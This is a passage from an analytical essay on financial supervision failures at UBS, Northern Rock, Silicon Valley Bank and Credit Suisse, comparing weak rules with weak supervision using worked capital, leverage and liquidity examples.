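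## UBS: low-risk ratings, little capital and a supervisor who did not see the exposure

UBS, the larger of the two big Swiss banks, lost heavily on the same kind of super-senior tranches as Citigroup. The OCC had about 50 examiners in Citigroup's main bank alone, while the Swiss Federal Banking Commission had 25 people for UBS and Credit Suisse together, and they relied largely on what the banks told them. Swiss capital requirements, however, were stricter than the international minimum. UBS's case therefore helps to distinguish the effects of weak rules from those of weak supervision.

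### $50 billion that barely appeared in the risk reports

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) puts UBS's write-downs for 2007 and the first half of 2008 at about $42.8 billion, far more than at most of its competitors. Super-senior tranches were the largest source. UBS held about $50 billion of them before the crisis and lost about $21.7 billion, or 43%, on them. Dillon Read Capital Management, an investment business that UBS had set up partly for rich clients, accounted for 22% of the write-downs. The desk that managed the group's liquidity reserve had put some of it into AAA asset-backed securities, assuming it could sell them within a month. It could not, and UBS wrote down almost $2 billion of the reserve.

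UBS's board wanted the investment bank to catch up with its rivals, and assembling CDOs was a growing business. Super-senior tranches paid too little interest to attract many investors, so UBS's CDO desk kept them. Its managers believed this made the bank safer, because UBS hedged finished tranches but not the mortgage securities waiting to go into a CDO. UBS added to its tranches in the first half of 2007, after some competitors had begun cutting back in the third quarter of 2006.

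The Commission found that UBS did not know the size or nature of its exposure until August 2007. Senior managers had no overview of the bank's subprime positions. Their reports showed net figures, which left out any position that UBS considered hedged. Internal auditors warned a senior risk committee that AAA tranches of CDOs could lose their protection suddenly, and the committee asked for a detailed analysis of the investment bank's positions. The results arrived after the crisis had begun. UBS's research analysts were also publishing gloomy reports on subprime mortgages, but even they did not expect losses on AAA securities.

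### A hedge for the first 3%

UBS bought protection on some of its super-senior tranches from specialist bond insurers, whose ability to pay, like AIG's, depended on the insured securities not all falling in value together. On others, it bought protection against only the first 2–4% of losses. UBS's risk reports treated both groups as fully hedged.

The capital rules reinforced the mistake. UBS held the tranches in its trading book, which is meant for assets a bank intends to trade. International rules from 1996 let a bank calculate the capital for these assets with its own model of value at risk (VaR), a loss that it should exceed only rarely. If a position has a ten-day VaR of $2 million at 99% confidence, it should lose more than $2 million in only one ten-day period out of a hundred, but VaR does not measure how much more. Such models rely on past price movements, so a security whose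 price has hardly moved needs very little capital. UBS also used the tranches' AAA ratings in its measurements.

If a $1 billion tranche hedged against the first 3% of losses falls by 30%, it loses $300 million. The hedge pays $30 million and UBS bears the other $270 million. The rules require capital of at least roughly three times the VaR, so a hypothetical VaR of $2 million, or 0.2% of the tranche, would require at least about $6 million. If the bank's model treats the hedge as removing the price risk, the requirement falls to about zero. The table leaves out smaller charges.

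| Treatment of the tranche | Capital ($m) | Loss after the hedge ($m) | Loss beyond the capital ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading book, price risk treated as hedged | 0 | 270 | 270 |
| Trading book, VaR of 0.2% | 6 | 270 | 264 |
| 8% capital, 20% risk weight | 16 | 270 | 254 |
| 8% capital, 100% risk weight | 80 | 270 | 190 |

Even the full capital requirement in the last row would have covered less than a fifth of what UBS lost. It would have come to $4 billion on the $50 billion that the bank held.

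Switzerland's stricter standards did little to help. FINMA (2009), the authority that took over the Commission's work that year, pointed out that Swiss requirements for the big banks had already been well above international standards. These banks had to hold 120% of the international minimum, but that minimum was based on a measure that missed the risk. The extra 20% raised a $6 million requirement to only $7.2 million and added nothing where the requirement was zero.

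### Borrowing cheaply to earn a thin margin

The Commission describes the tranches as a carry trade, borrowing at a low interest rate to hold an asset that pays slightly more. Suppose a tranche pays 5.30% a year, UBS's investment bank can borrow from the rest of the group at 5.10%, and the hedge costs 0.10%. The desk earns the remaining 0.10%, or $1 million a year on $1 billion. With so thin a margin, the trade is worth doing only on a huge scale.

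The profit also depended on cheap funding. UBS had an AA+ credit rating and lent to all of its businesses on the same terms. In the example, a firm borrowing at 5.25% would lose money on the same tranche. UBS also did not require a desk to borrow for as long as it might need to hold its assets. Managers discussed charging more for riskier uses of the money but did not start doing so until mid-2007.

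A limit on the size of the balance sheet would have restrained the trade even if every risk model had been wrong. Senior managers had talked about limits since 2005, but in March 2007 a risk committee turned down a request for firm limits. UBS imposed them in mid-2007.

The Commission's judgement on UBS's balance-sheet growth is odd. It lists the bank's inattention to that growth among its significant failures, and it concludes that UBS broke its legal duty to conduct its business properly. Yet it also says that operating without balance-sheet limits was a legitimate business decision to which a supervisor could not object. If a supervisor could not object to unlimited growth in assets that needed almost no capital, it had given up one of the few ways to notice the danger.

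### What the supervisor asked, and what UBS answered

The Commission's report is mainly about the bank, with a single sentence stating that the supervisory authorities also failed to recognise the risks in time. FINMA went further a year later, admitting weaknesses and a "partial lack of effectiveness in banking supervision". The fullest account is *Die Behörden unter dem Druck der Finanzkrise und der Herausgabe von UBS-Kundendaten* (2010), by two parliamentary oversight committees, the Control Committees (Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen).

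According to the committees, the Commission knew by the end of 2006 that the American mortgage market had deteriorated sharply. In February 2007 it asked UBS about its subprime exposure. At a meeting in London on 9 March, the investment bank's chief risk officer replied that UBS might even profit from a further decline. His figures left out the super-senior tranches and Dillon Read Capital Management's positions. The Commission believed him and did no further analysis. When the Swiss National Bank, the country's central bank, asked about UBS that month, the Commission passed on the same reassurance.

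In May 2007 the two authorities discussed stress tests with both big banks. The banks had chosen the scenarios themselves, and their worst estimated loss was 2–3 billion francs. The Commission's director later said that he had doubted these figures and wanted a closer look, but the crisis began first. UBS lost more than 12 billion francs in the last quarter of 2007.

The Commission also failed to combine what its staff knew. Credit Suisse had begun reducing its subprime exposure in late 2006, after its American mortgage business reported that borrowers were falling behind. The officials supervising UBS did not hear of this from their colleagues supervising Credit Suisse. The Commission's experts on risk models paid too little attention to what the investment bank was doing, and the teams supervising the two banks did not know the models' weaknesses. External auditors had certified UBS's controls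 as adequate from 2005 to 2007.

Cédric Tille and Charles Wyplosz, two economists whom the committees consulted, partly defended the supervisor. They argued that supervisors who rely on a bank's information cannot be expected to find problems that the bank's own managers have missed. Hans Geiger, a finance professor who advised the Swiss government, proposed a fairer test. He argued that a supervisor does not need to know a bank's positions but must know whether the bank knows them.

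The Commission had reasons to doubt that UBS did. In 2006 UBS had left many of the Commission's requests for information unanswered, and the Commission had found the bank's reports slow and poor. According to Zemp's (2009) legal commentary on FINMA's review, *Rapport de la FINMA sur la crise et la surveillance des marchés*, the Commission had repeatedly complained that UBS's risk controllers lacked resources. It had also pressed UBS, without success, for stronger checks on certain deals before they went ahead. The 2008 investigation found that, for deals with the 2–4% hedges, UBS began its approval process only after it had bought or kept the tranche.

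The Commission had also noticed how little capital UBS held relative to its total assets. *GPK-Bericht behandelt nur Krisenmanagement*, a critique from the Swiss trade union federation (SGB), puts equity at about 2% of total assets. According to Zemp, UBS replied that the ratio reflected its reporting method, that its assets were liquid and of excellent quality, and that it could borrow cheaply. The first point had some merit, since a derivatives dealer reports larger total assets under international accounting standards than under American ones. The Commission needed to check the second claim, about the quality and liquidity of the assets, but it accepted UBS's explanation and did not investigate.

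### Was 25 people too few?

Before the crisis, the combined assets of UBS and Credit Suisse were almost eight times Switzerland's annual output. Tille and Wyplosz calculated that each official supervising the big banks was responsible for 75.4 billion francs of assets. The figure for all Swiss banks was 22.2 billion, compared with 7.1 billion in the United States and 66.7 billion in Britain. In 2007 the International Monetary Fund urged the Commission to inspect the big banks on site more often. In March of that year, the Commission told parliament it had enough staff for the big banks.

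Tille and Wyplosz contrast this with Spain, where the central bank kept a permanent team of 40 in each large bank and, they say, forbade the banks to buy derivatives tied to American property. But the resident team of supervisors at Citigroup was at least as large and did not stop the same kind of trade. More Swiss examiners could have asked more questions, but they would also have needed to be willing to refuse something they did not understand. The 25 officials did ask UBS about subprime mortgages in February 2007, and they could have seen without a larger team that the answer was unsupported.

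Their deference had several causes. Foreign supervisors and rating agencies admired UBS as much as the Swiss did, and the bank was earning record profits. Geiger thought the Commission was too impressed by UBS's image as a model pupil, though he found no sign that the Commission depended on the bank. Zemp describes a general fear in Switzerland that stricter rules than those abroad would make Swiss banks less competitive. The Commission had argued for tougher international capital standards and lost, and its chairman later said that such proposals had no political chance in 2005 and 2006.

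### The rescue of October 2008

Once the crisis began, the Commission became much more forceful. By 24 August 2007 it had obtained a realistic figure for UBS's net subprime exposure, $53.1 billion. It raised the capital requirement for both big banks to 130% of the international minimum, but no higher, because it feared making their problems worse. In February 2008 it told UBS to get rid of certain mortgage assets, and in March it called for the chairman, Marcel Ospel, to resign.

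UBS raised new capital from private investors, and at the end of September 2008 its capital ratio was far above the legal minimum. But customers withdrew a net 83.6 billion francs in the third quarter, more than half of it from the wealth management business. After Lehman's bankruptcy, UBS could hardly borrow for longer than overnight.

UBS asked the government for help on 14 October, and the government agreed the next day, according to the Control Committees of the Federal Assembly's *The Swiss authorities under the pressure of the financial crisis* (2010). The state bought 6 billion francs of notes that would convert into UBS shares. The Swiss National Bank agreed to finance a separate vehicle to take over up to $60 billion of UBS's illiquid assets, a limit it later cut to $38.7 billion. The committees judged the rescue well timed and effective. They were much harsher about the Commission's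 supervision in the years before, saying it had depended on other people's information, failed to follow up its own criticisms and lacked scepticism.

### Better rules or a harder question

On the first of the four questions, the Commission had legal power over all of UBS, including the CDO desk and Dillon Read Capital Management. Extending the regulatory perimeter would have made little difference to the Commission's view of the tranches. It was unaware of the exposure because it had accepted an incomplete answer, not because UBS had a right to withhold the data.

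The rules permitted the position and made it profitable. Acharya and colleagues assumed for conduits that capital costs 5 percentage points a year more than debt. At that rate, the $6 million of capital in the example would cost $300,000 a year, leaving most of the $1 million margin. Full capital of $80 million would cost $4 million a year and turn the trade into a loss. In December 2008 the Commission ordered the big banks to hold double the risk-weighted capital in good times, but the trade would still have been profitable with $12 million of capital.

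The leverage limit that the Commission introduced at the same time is better suited to this trade, because it does not depend on ratings or models. The Swiss National Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2009) recommends capital of at least 5% of total assets in good times. A bank at that limit would need $50 million of capital for the $1 billion tranche, at a cost of $2.5 million a year. Such a rule would probably have deterred UBS even if the supervisor had noticed nothing.

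The Commission could also have used its discretion. UBS's internal reports show that the subprime positions on which it would lose money if the market fell grew from $32.9 billion in March 2007 to $75.7 billion in July. At the London meeting, the Commission could have asked for a list of every mortgage position, leaving out hedges, and told UBS to buy nothing more until it produced one. UBS might have needed months to do so, since its own internal analysis took that long. But a freeze during those months would have prevented more than half of the July exposure, and nobody would have had to forecast American house prices. The Commission later regretted not pressing harder in March, when UBS still had some room to act.

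## Northern Rock: an ordinary mortgage bank that ran out of funding

Northern Rock, based in Newcastle upon Tyne, took savings and lent to British home buyers, and did virtually no subprime lending. Its business was easier to understand than that of Citigroup or UBS, global groups with trading desks that few outsiders understood. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) alone was responsible for keeping it sound, so its failure cannot be blamed on rivalry or gaps between supervisors. In September 2007 it suffered the first run by depositors on a British bank since 1866.

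### Growth beyond its deposits

Northern Rock was a building society, a savings and mortgage bank owned by its customers, until it became a listed company in 1997. According to Shin's *Reflections on Northern Rock* (2009), its assets grew from £17.4 billion in June 1998 to £113.5 billion in June 2007, an average of 23.2% a year. By June 2007 it was Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender. The National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) says the bank accounted for 18.9% of net mortgage lending in the first half of that year.

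Northern Rock won borrowers by offering cheap mortgages, so it needed more cheap funding than its savers could supply. Retail deposits, the savings of ordinary customers, rose only from £10.4 billion to about £24 billion over those nine years, and their share of the bank's funding fell from 60% to 23%.

Most of the rest came from securitisation. Northern Rock transferred mortgages to a trust called Granite, and a separate company sold notes to investors and repaid them from the borrowers' mortgage payments. Northern Rock also sold covered bonds, which are long-term bonds backed by a particular pool of mortgages and by a claim on the bank itself. Finally, it borrowed from other banks and institutional investors, often for less than six months. Shin calls this last kind of borrowing wholesale funding, and the table uses the term in the same way, although other writers use it for everything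 except retail deposits.

| Source of funding | June 2007 (£bn) | Share in June | December 2007 (£bn) | Change (£bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securitised notes | 45.7 | 44% | 43.1 | −2.6 |
| Wholesale funding | 26.7 | 25% | 11.5 | −15.2 |
| Retail deposits | 24.4 | 23% | 10.5 | −13.9 |
| Covered bonds | 8.1 | 8% | 8.9 | +0.8 |
| Bank of England loan | 0 | 0% | 28.5 | +28.5 |

Other British banks had been moving the same way, though not nearly as far as Northern Rock. At the median large bank, the share of funding that came from sources other than retail deposits rose from 27.8% in 2000 to 47.8% in 2007.

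Northern Rock also had very little capital. In June 2007 its assets were 58 times its common equity (the ordinary shareholders' stake), up from 23 times in 1998. Its capital was higher by regulators' measure, which also counted preference shares and some long-term debt. Although its whole business was mortgages, Northern Rock had borrowed more relative to its common equity than Bear Stearns had.

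### From the market freeze to the queues

Northern Rock needed investors to renew its short-term loans and, because it was making about 1,000 mortgage loans a day, to keep buying new Granite notes. Both became doubtful on 9 August 2007, when BNP Paribas froze its funds and the market for conduits' commercial paper seized up. Northern Rock's managers told the FSA about the problem on 13 August, and the Bank of England heard the next day.

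For the next month the authorities tried to arrange a quiet sale. By 24 August three banks had expressed interest, but two dropped out within a fortnight. The third, Lloyds TSB, wanted the Bank of England to stand ready to lend between £20 billion and £30 billion. Northern Rock had planned to raise about £4 billion by selling Granite notes that autumn, but in September the underwriter withdrew. Existing lenders were mostly still renewing their loans, but for shorter periods and at higher rates. On 11 September Northern Rock's auditors warned the FSA that the bank might not be able to stay in business.

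At 8.30 pm on 13 September, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for help. The official announcement followed at 7 am the next day, according to the timetable in *The Run on the Rock*, the *Fifth Report* of the Treasury Committee, a committee of MPs, published in January 2008. Queues formed outside branches and the bank's website collapsed. Customers withdrew £4.6 billion, a fifth of the bank's retail deposits, between Friday 14 and Monday 17 September.

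The customers had good reason to queue. British deposit insurance covered the first £2,000 of savings in full and 90% of the next £33,000, so a customer with £35,000 stood to lose £3,300, and one with £50,000 stood to lose £18,300. They might also have waited months for their money, because British law gave depositors no special treatment when a bank became insolvent. The run eased only after the government promised on 17 September to guarantee existing deposits, and customers still withdrew another £4.4 billion by the end of the month.

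The Treasury extended its guarantees to cover up to £51 billion of the bank's debts. It rejected the last two private bids and nationalised Northern Rock on 22 February 2008.

Mervyn King, the Bank of England's governor during the crisis, later said that Northern Rock "literally ran out of money" (Taipei Times, 2017). That describes the failure well, though it may suggest that the bank's loans were sounder than they were. "Together" loans, which could reach 125% of a home's value, made up just over a quarter of its lending in the first eight months of 2007. At the end of 2008 they accounted for about 30% of its mortgages but 75% of its repossessions. Northern Rock lost £1.4 billion that year, and the Public Accounts Committee's *Creation and Sale of Northern Rock plc* (2012) expected the rescue to cost taxpayers about £2 billion. Much of this damage came after the run, when the housing market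 fell. But the bank had so little capital that it could not have absorbed many such losses even if its lenders had kept funding it.

### Which creditors ran first

Shin argues that the damaging run on Northern Rock happened out of public view, when professional lenders declined to renew their loans to the bank. Savers began queuing only after the central bank had stepped in, but television pictures of the queues made it look as if savers had brought the bank down.

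The figures fit his account. By December the Bank of England had lent £28.5 billion, almost exactly the total that wholesale lenders and retail depositors had withdrawn. Granite's existing notes contributed little to the outflow because investors could not demand early repayment. Only 23% of the £31.1 billion of notes outstanding at the end of 2005 came due during 2006. Securitisation hurt Northern Rock mainly because the bank could not sell new notes.

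Shin adds that the customers in the queues were the most loyal savers. Between December 2006 and December 2007, branch deposits fell by 46%, from £5.6 billion to £3 billion, while postal, telephone, internet and offshore deposits fell by 56%, from £17.1 billion to £7.4 billion. This part of the argument is weaker, because the gap is modest and balances a year apart cannot show who left first. The sequence of events is much stronger evidence that wholesale lenders moved before savers.

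In August 2007 lenders were pulling back from everyone who borrowed the way Northern Rock did, so Shin doubts that they left mainly for fear that others would leave first. Suppose a lending bank has assets of 100, capital of 5 and a policy of keeping assets at no more than 20 times capital. It loses 2 on American mortgages, which leaves capital of 3 and assets of 98. It must now cut its assets to 60, and the easiest loans to cut are those about to come due. If 10 of its assets are short-term loans to Northern Rock, it may prudently let them all lapse without having any view about Northern Rock's mortgages, and Northern Rock experiences this as a run.

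### Eight meetings in two and a half years

In October 2007 the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, asked his internal auditors to review its supervision of Northern Rock since January 2005. The Financial Services Authority published a summary in March 2008. The auditors identified four failings:

- The supervisors did not press the bank's managers about how changing markets threatened its business model.
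- Their own managers did not adequately check the quality of their work.
- Too few people were supervising the bank directly.
- The FSA did not make sure that its supervisors used all the information it had about risk.

The auditors placed Northern Rock at "the extreme end of the spectrum" among the firms they reviewed and said the FSA did not generally treat important firms this way.

Moore (2008), in *The blame game*, reports that supervisors held eight regular meetings with Northern Rock between January 2005 and 9 August 2007, compared with an average of 43 for the five largest retail banks. They held none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Of those seven, five were on the same day and two were by telephone. Northern Rock was also the only firm in the FSA's high-impact category without a programme for reducing its risks.

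Until June 2006, a department that mainly supervised insurers was in charge of Northern Rock. A team whose only other major firm was an insurance group then supervised it until February 2007, when the bank was grouped with other deposit-takers. Three heads of department were responsible for it in that time.

The most important decision came in February 2006, when an internal FSA panel reviewed Northern Rock and set its next full review for three years later, rather than the two the supervisory team had proposed (Pollock, 2008, *FSA's many failings*; The CFO, *Risk lessons from the FSA*). That review would have fallen in early 2009. The auditors could not fully reconstruct how officials had reached their view, because records of key meetings were missing. The FSA did not require supervisors to give such panels any developed financial analysis, so the panel might not have seen how far Northern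 Rock's funding differed from other banks'. Sants later conceded that three years was far too long (Accountancy Age, *FSA to consider Rock lessons*).

Understaffing explains less at Northern Rock than it might at UBS, whose supervisor did not know about the dangerous positions. Northern Rock published its funding mix in its accounts, and Mayes and Geoffrey Wood observe in *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode* that its aggressive use of wholesale markets was no secret. One official could have read the annual report in an afternoon and asked what the bank would do if those markets closed.

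### More dividends, less capital

In mid-2007 the FSA approved Northern Rock's own model for calculating how much capital its loans required under the Basel II standards. The model lowered the requirement, and the bank announced a higher dividend.

Such an approval could greatly reduce the capital a mortgage bank needed. The older rules gave most home loans a risk weight of 50%, so £100 billion of mortgages required £4 billion of capital at 8%. If a bank's model supported a weight of, say, 15%, the requirement would fall to £1.2 billion. The lower weight reflected how rarely British borrowers defaulted at the time. But the model measured losses on mortgages and did not cover the threat to Northern Rock, which was that nobody would lend it the money to keep them.

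Refusing the dividend would not have saved the bank, because its common equity was only about £2 billion and it came to owe the Bank of England £28.5 billion. The approval is more useful as evidence of what the FSA was paying attention to. Weeks before the freeze, officials were in effect agreeing that Northern Rock had capital to spare. In *Banking Crisis*, the Treasury Committee later suggested that the Basel capital rules may have made matters worse by distracting leading experts.

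### The rule that would have caught it

Northern Rock could get into this position without breaking any liquidity rule. The Basel standards set minimum capital but no minimum liquidity. The FSA's own liquidity test for such banks checked whether they had enough liquid assets to cover about five working days of sterling outflows. It was meant to give banks time in an emergency. Northern Rock lasted for five weeks after 9 August, so a five-day test could hardly have exposed its weakness. According to the news report *FSA blasted over Northern Rock “failure”*, the Treasury Committee concluded that the liquidity regime "is flawed".

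A stricter rule might have required banks to hold enough liquid assets to survive for six months without renewing wholesale loans. Going by what happened, Northern Rock would have needed about £15 billion, or 13% of its total assets. If those assets earned half a percentage point less than the bank paid for its funds, holding them would have cost £75 million a year. Northern Rock could have avoided some of that cost by borrowing for longer or growing more slowly, and either would have made it safer.

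Shin recommends liquidity requirements together with a simple cap on leverage. Capping assets at 33 times common equity would have forced Northern Rock to hold about £3.4 billion of equity instead of £2 billion. This would have reassured some lenders, but the bank would still have been short of cash if all its lenders withdrew at once, so the liquidity requirement would have mattered more.

The FSA both wrote the British rules and supervised the banks, so it was responsible for both faults, but they were different faults. A diligent supervisor applying the existing liquidity test would have found the bank compliant, and would have had to rely on his own judgement to demand something stricter. A six-month rule would have applied even if supervisors had never visited the bank.

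### Would better supervision have changed the outcome?

Sants accepted that the supervision had been unacceptable, but said it was "impossible to judge" whether this affected the outcome. The FSA's board went further and said it was "by no means the case" that acceptable supervision would have made a difference. In a press report, Walsh (2008) quotes Vince Cable, a Liberal Democrat MP, calling that sort of claim a "total cop-out". The Treasury Committee blamed the bank's directors first, for a "reckless business model", but also found that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty to stop the bank endangering the financial system.

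Sants had an interest in the answer, but some evidence supports him. Callum McCarthy, the FSA's chairman, told MPs that the credit crunch had been "nearly impossible" to predict and admitted that the FSA's stress tests had left out a general crisis in credit markets, according to *FSA under fire over Northern Rock*. A conscientious supervisor following the agency's normal methods might therefore have held 43 meetings without ever testing for such a crisis. Bradford & Bingley, one of the two British banks most like Northern Rock, also needed a government rescue, in September 2008. If the auditors were right that Northern Rock's treatment was exceptional, Bradford & Bingley was probably supervised more normally, yet it still failed, although in a far worse market.

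It would also have started late. Assuming Northern Rock grew at its average rate, it was already about three-quarters of its final size when the panel met in February 2006. Stopping its growth then would have left a bank of roughly £86 billion that still depended on wholesale lenders.

But the FSA could have asked for more than slower growth. During the 18 months when investors were eager to lend, it could have told Northern Rock to replace short-term borrowing with longer-term borrowing and build up liquid assets. The bank would have complained that competitors faced no such demand, and its profits would have suffered. Yet to justify the demand, the FSA needed only to assume that markets might close for a few months. The answer to Sants is that supervision at the FSA's normal standard might well have failed, but supervision that questioned the business model had a fair chance of leaving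 the bank able to last until it found a buyer. The board's version is too easy on the agency because it treats the agency's own standard as the best anyone could expect.

### Money from outside the banking system

The perimeter explanation still has some merit here. Northern Rock relied on the same short-term funding market as the conduits and structured investment vehicles, and the trouble in that market began with vehicles whose capital no bank regulator controlled. If those vehicles had been smaller or better protected, the freeze of August 2007 might have been milder, and Northern Rock might have sold its September notes.

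Extending British regulation to Northern Rock's lenders would have been difficult, though. In 2006 the bank raised longer-term wholesale money from investors in the United States, Europe, Asia and Australia, most of whom were beyond the reach of British law. Some of its other lenders were banks that regulators already supervised, and they cut their lending for prudent reasons. The FSA could control how much Northern Rock borrowed and for how long, regardless of who the lenders were or where they were based. Shin thinks that for a bank with so much leverage, the run "was just a matter of when the next pullback in funding conditions would arrive". Better regulation of the market might have delayed the pullback, but the bank would still have been exposed when it came.

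## After the reforms: Silicon Valley Bank, Credit Suisse and lenders outside banking

After 2008, governments acted on both explanations of the crisis. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let a council of regulators put large non-banks under Federal Reserve supervision. The council designated four companies, including AIG, but by late 2018 none of them remained designated. New rules sent most standard derivatives through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both. Banks had to hold more capital. According to Tarullo, the larger ones also had to meet liquidity requirements, take stress tests, limit their exposure to any single counterparty and plan for their own failure. Despite these reforms, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023 and the Swiss authorities had to rescue Credit Suisse, which, like SVB, was well inside the regulatory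 perimeter.

### A large bet on interest rates

SVB took deposits from technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that financed them. Its assets grew from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's inspector general. SVB put much of the money into long-term Treasury bonds and government-backed mortgage securities. Such securities are very unlikely to default, but they lose value when interest rates rise, because buyers can get a better return on new bonds.

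A bond's duration roughly measures this risk. If the duration is D years and yields rise by y percentage points, the price falls by about D × y per cent. SVB's securities had an average duration of 6.2 years. It held $125 billion of them in 2021, and its equity was about $15 billion.

| Rise in yields (percentage points) | Fall in value | Loss on $125bn ($bn) | Equity left ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
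| 1 | 6.2% | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 12.4% | 15.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 18.6% | 23.3 | −8.3 |

Between March and December 2022, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from 0.25% to 4.5%. Long-term yields rose less, but by enough that SVB's equity at the end of 2022 would have been minus $3 billion at market prices, according to an estimate Tarullo cites.

SVB's official capital ratios nevertheless stayed well above the minimum. A bank can record bonds at cost if it says it will hold them to maturity, so a fall in their price does not reduce its capital. All but the largest banks could also leave losses on their other bonds out of their capital until they sold them. Applying the largest banks' rule to SVB would have made little difference. Comati calculates in *Anatomy of a Supervisory Failure* that only about 20% of SVB's securities were not classified as held to maturity when it failed, and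 SVB lost just $1.8 billion when it sold nearly all of these.

A bank can survive losses like this if its depositors stay, because it can keep paying them low interest while market rates rise. But 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, mostly because they exceeded the $250,000 limit. Across the industry, the share was about 45%. Many of SVB's uninsured deposits belonged to start-ups that were spending their cash and, in 2022, could not easily raise more.

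### A quarter of the deposits in one day

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced the $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise new capital. The next day customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that day. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. SVB's customers left unusually quickly because they were a close network of companies and investors who shared their alarm on social media.

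Signature Bank failed within days of SVB, and First Republic several weeks later. The authorities protected even the uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature, and SVB's failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion. Tarullo thinks First Republic might have survived if the other two had not failed first.

### Thirty-one unresolved findings

The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision of SVB in less than seven weeks. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" in his covering letter and said that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. The review lets readers compare what the examiners knew with what they did.

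| Date | What examiners found or knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Basic weaknesses in how SVB managed liquidity | Issued six findings but kept the satisfactory rating |
| May 2022 | SVB's risk management was "not effective" | Issued three more findings |
| July 2022 | SVB failed its own liquidity stress test | Accepted that the shortfall was "operational" |
| August 2022 | Weak governance across the bank | Made their first downgrade since 2017 |
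| November 2022 | SVB's interest rate models were unreliable | Issued a finding and planned another downgrade |
| March 2023 | 31 findings were still open, about three times as many as at similar banks | Had not yet delivered an enforcement memorandum after more than seven months' work |

Examiners noticed weaknesses in SVB's handling of interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but until November 2022 they raised them only as advice. In April 2022 SVB's model showed that the bank had exceeded its own limit on this risk. Managers responded by changing the model to assume that deposits would stay longer, which brought the figure back under the limit. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank if rates rose. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning to supervisors than a bank changing its model because it dislikes the result.

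The review describes officials who kept collecting evidence and waiting for consensus. In November 2021 some of them doubted that they could lower a liquidity rating they had confirmed only in July. The supervisory team had grown from about 8 people to 20 that year, but it inherited a favourable view of the bank from the smaller team. The inspector general also blamed too few examiner hours, examiners' inexperience with large banks and a pause in examinations during the pandemic.

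Comati finds that SVB was close to or above the 99th percentile of regional banks for uninsured deposits throughout the decade before it failed, which anyone could see in published data. He argues that American supervisors check a bank's procedures when they should be checking its risks. Supervisors also missed a good chance to bargain with SVB in 2021, when the Federal Reserve approved its purchase of another bank, Boston Private, without conditions. Tarullo observes that banks tend to fix problems faster when they want permission for a merger.

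### Did regulation fail the supervisors?

Greg Feldberg, Carey Mott and Jill Cetina put more of the blame on the rules in their 2025 article, *How US Bank Regulation Failed SVB and Its Supervisors*. The best evidence for this view is a change Congress made in 2018 to Dodd-Frank, which had required stricter standards for banks with more than $50 billion of assets. After regional banks, including SVB, lobbied against this threshold, Congress raised it to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Fortune (2023) reports that the Federal Reserve's own 2019 rules then exempted banks below $250 billion from stress tests and other requirements. SVB was still below that threshold when it failed, with $212 billion of assets.

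This line was inside the regulatory perimeter. SVB still had a supervisor with legal power over the whole bank, but faced easier rules. The change also affected how officials used their discretion. According to the review, examiners avoided holding SVB to large-bank standards early because policymakers had told them to demand less of smaller banks. Weak rules can therefore weaken supervision, which makes it harder to divide the blame between the two.

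The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* rejects this part of the review, blaming inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate rises rather than the 2018 law. Neither side is neutral, since Barr arrived at the Fed in 2022 and was criticising his predecessors' rules, while the Forum is a centre-right think tank that generally favours lighter regulation.

The stricter rules would probably have helped less than their supporters suggest. One of them, the liquidity coverage ratio, requires a bank to hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of expected withdrawals. If the rule had assumed that 40% of SVB's $166 billion of deposits would leave in a month, SVB would have needed about $66 billion of liquid assets, but its customers tried to withdraw $142 billion in two days. A stress test would have exposed the danger only if it had included a sharp rise in interest rates.

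The events of July 2022 are also hard to reconcile with Feldberg, Mott and Cetina's argument. By then SVB was large enough that a binding rule required it to hold a 30-day liquidity buffer, based on its own stress test. SVB broke the rule, and supervisors had the data and the power to act. The review says they should have demanded immediate correction. Stricter rules in earlier years would have given examiners more violations to cite, but the examiners did not enforce the rule that SVB broke.

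### Credit Suisse and its 382 demands for improvement

Credit Suisse came close to insolvency a few days after SVB failed. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities announced that UBS would take it over, with state support. The Swiss supervisor had not known about UBS's main exposure before 2008, but it knew a great deal about Credit Suisse. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) reports 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022, which led to 382 demands for improvement, 113 of them high-risk or critical. About 40 of FINMA's staff were supervising the two big banks, compared with 25 before the 2008 crisis. FINMA also required extra capital and restricted some of Credit Suisse's business.

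None of this restored confidence. After years of scandals and losses, customers withdrew their money rapidly, often online, even though the bank met its capital requirements and had comfortable liquidity in the summer of 2022. FINMA concludes that its powers were too weak. It could not fine a bank or regularly publish its enforcement proceedings, and Switzerland had no regime that held named senior managers responsible for particular failings.

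FINMA has an interest in this conclusion. American supervisors could impose fines but failed to correct the problems at Citigroup or SVB, so FINMA might not have done much better with the same powers. FINMA also says it will demand extra capital for high risks more systematically in future, which suggests it could have used this power more before 2023.

Another dispute concerns Credit Suisse's parent company, which had the weakest capital position in the group. FINMA attributes this to a duty to grant capital relief that legislators introduced in 2013. A parliamentary inquiry that reported in December 2024 mostly blamed the collapse on the bank's managers, but it also called FINMA's supervision partly ineffective and criticised capital relief that FINMA had granted in 2017. Active supervision thus failed at Credit Suisse, partly because the officials who kept demanding improvements had also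 accepted capital that was weaker than it looked.

### Strains outside banking since 2020

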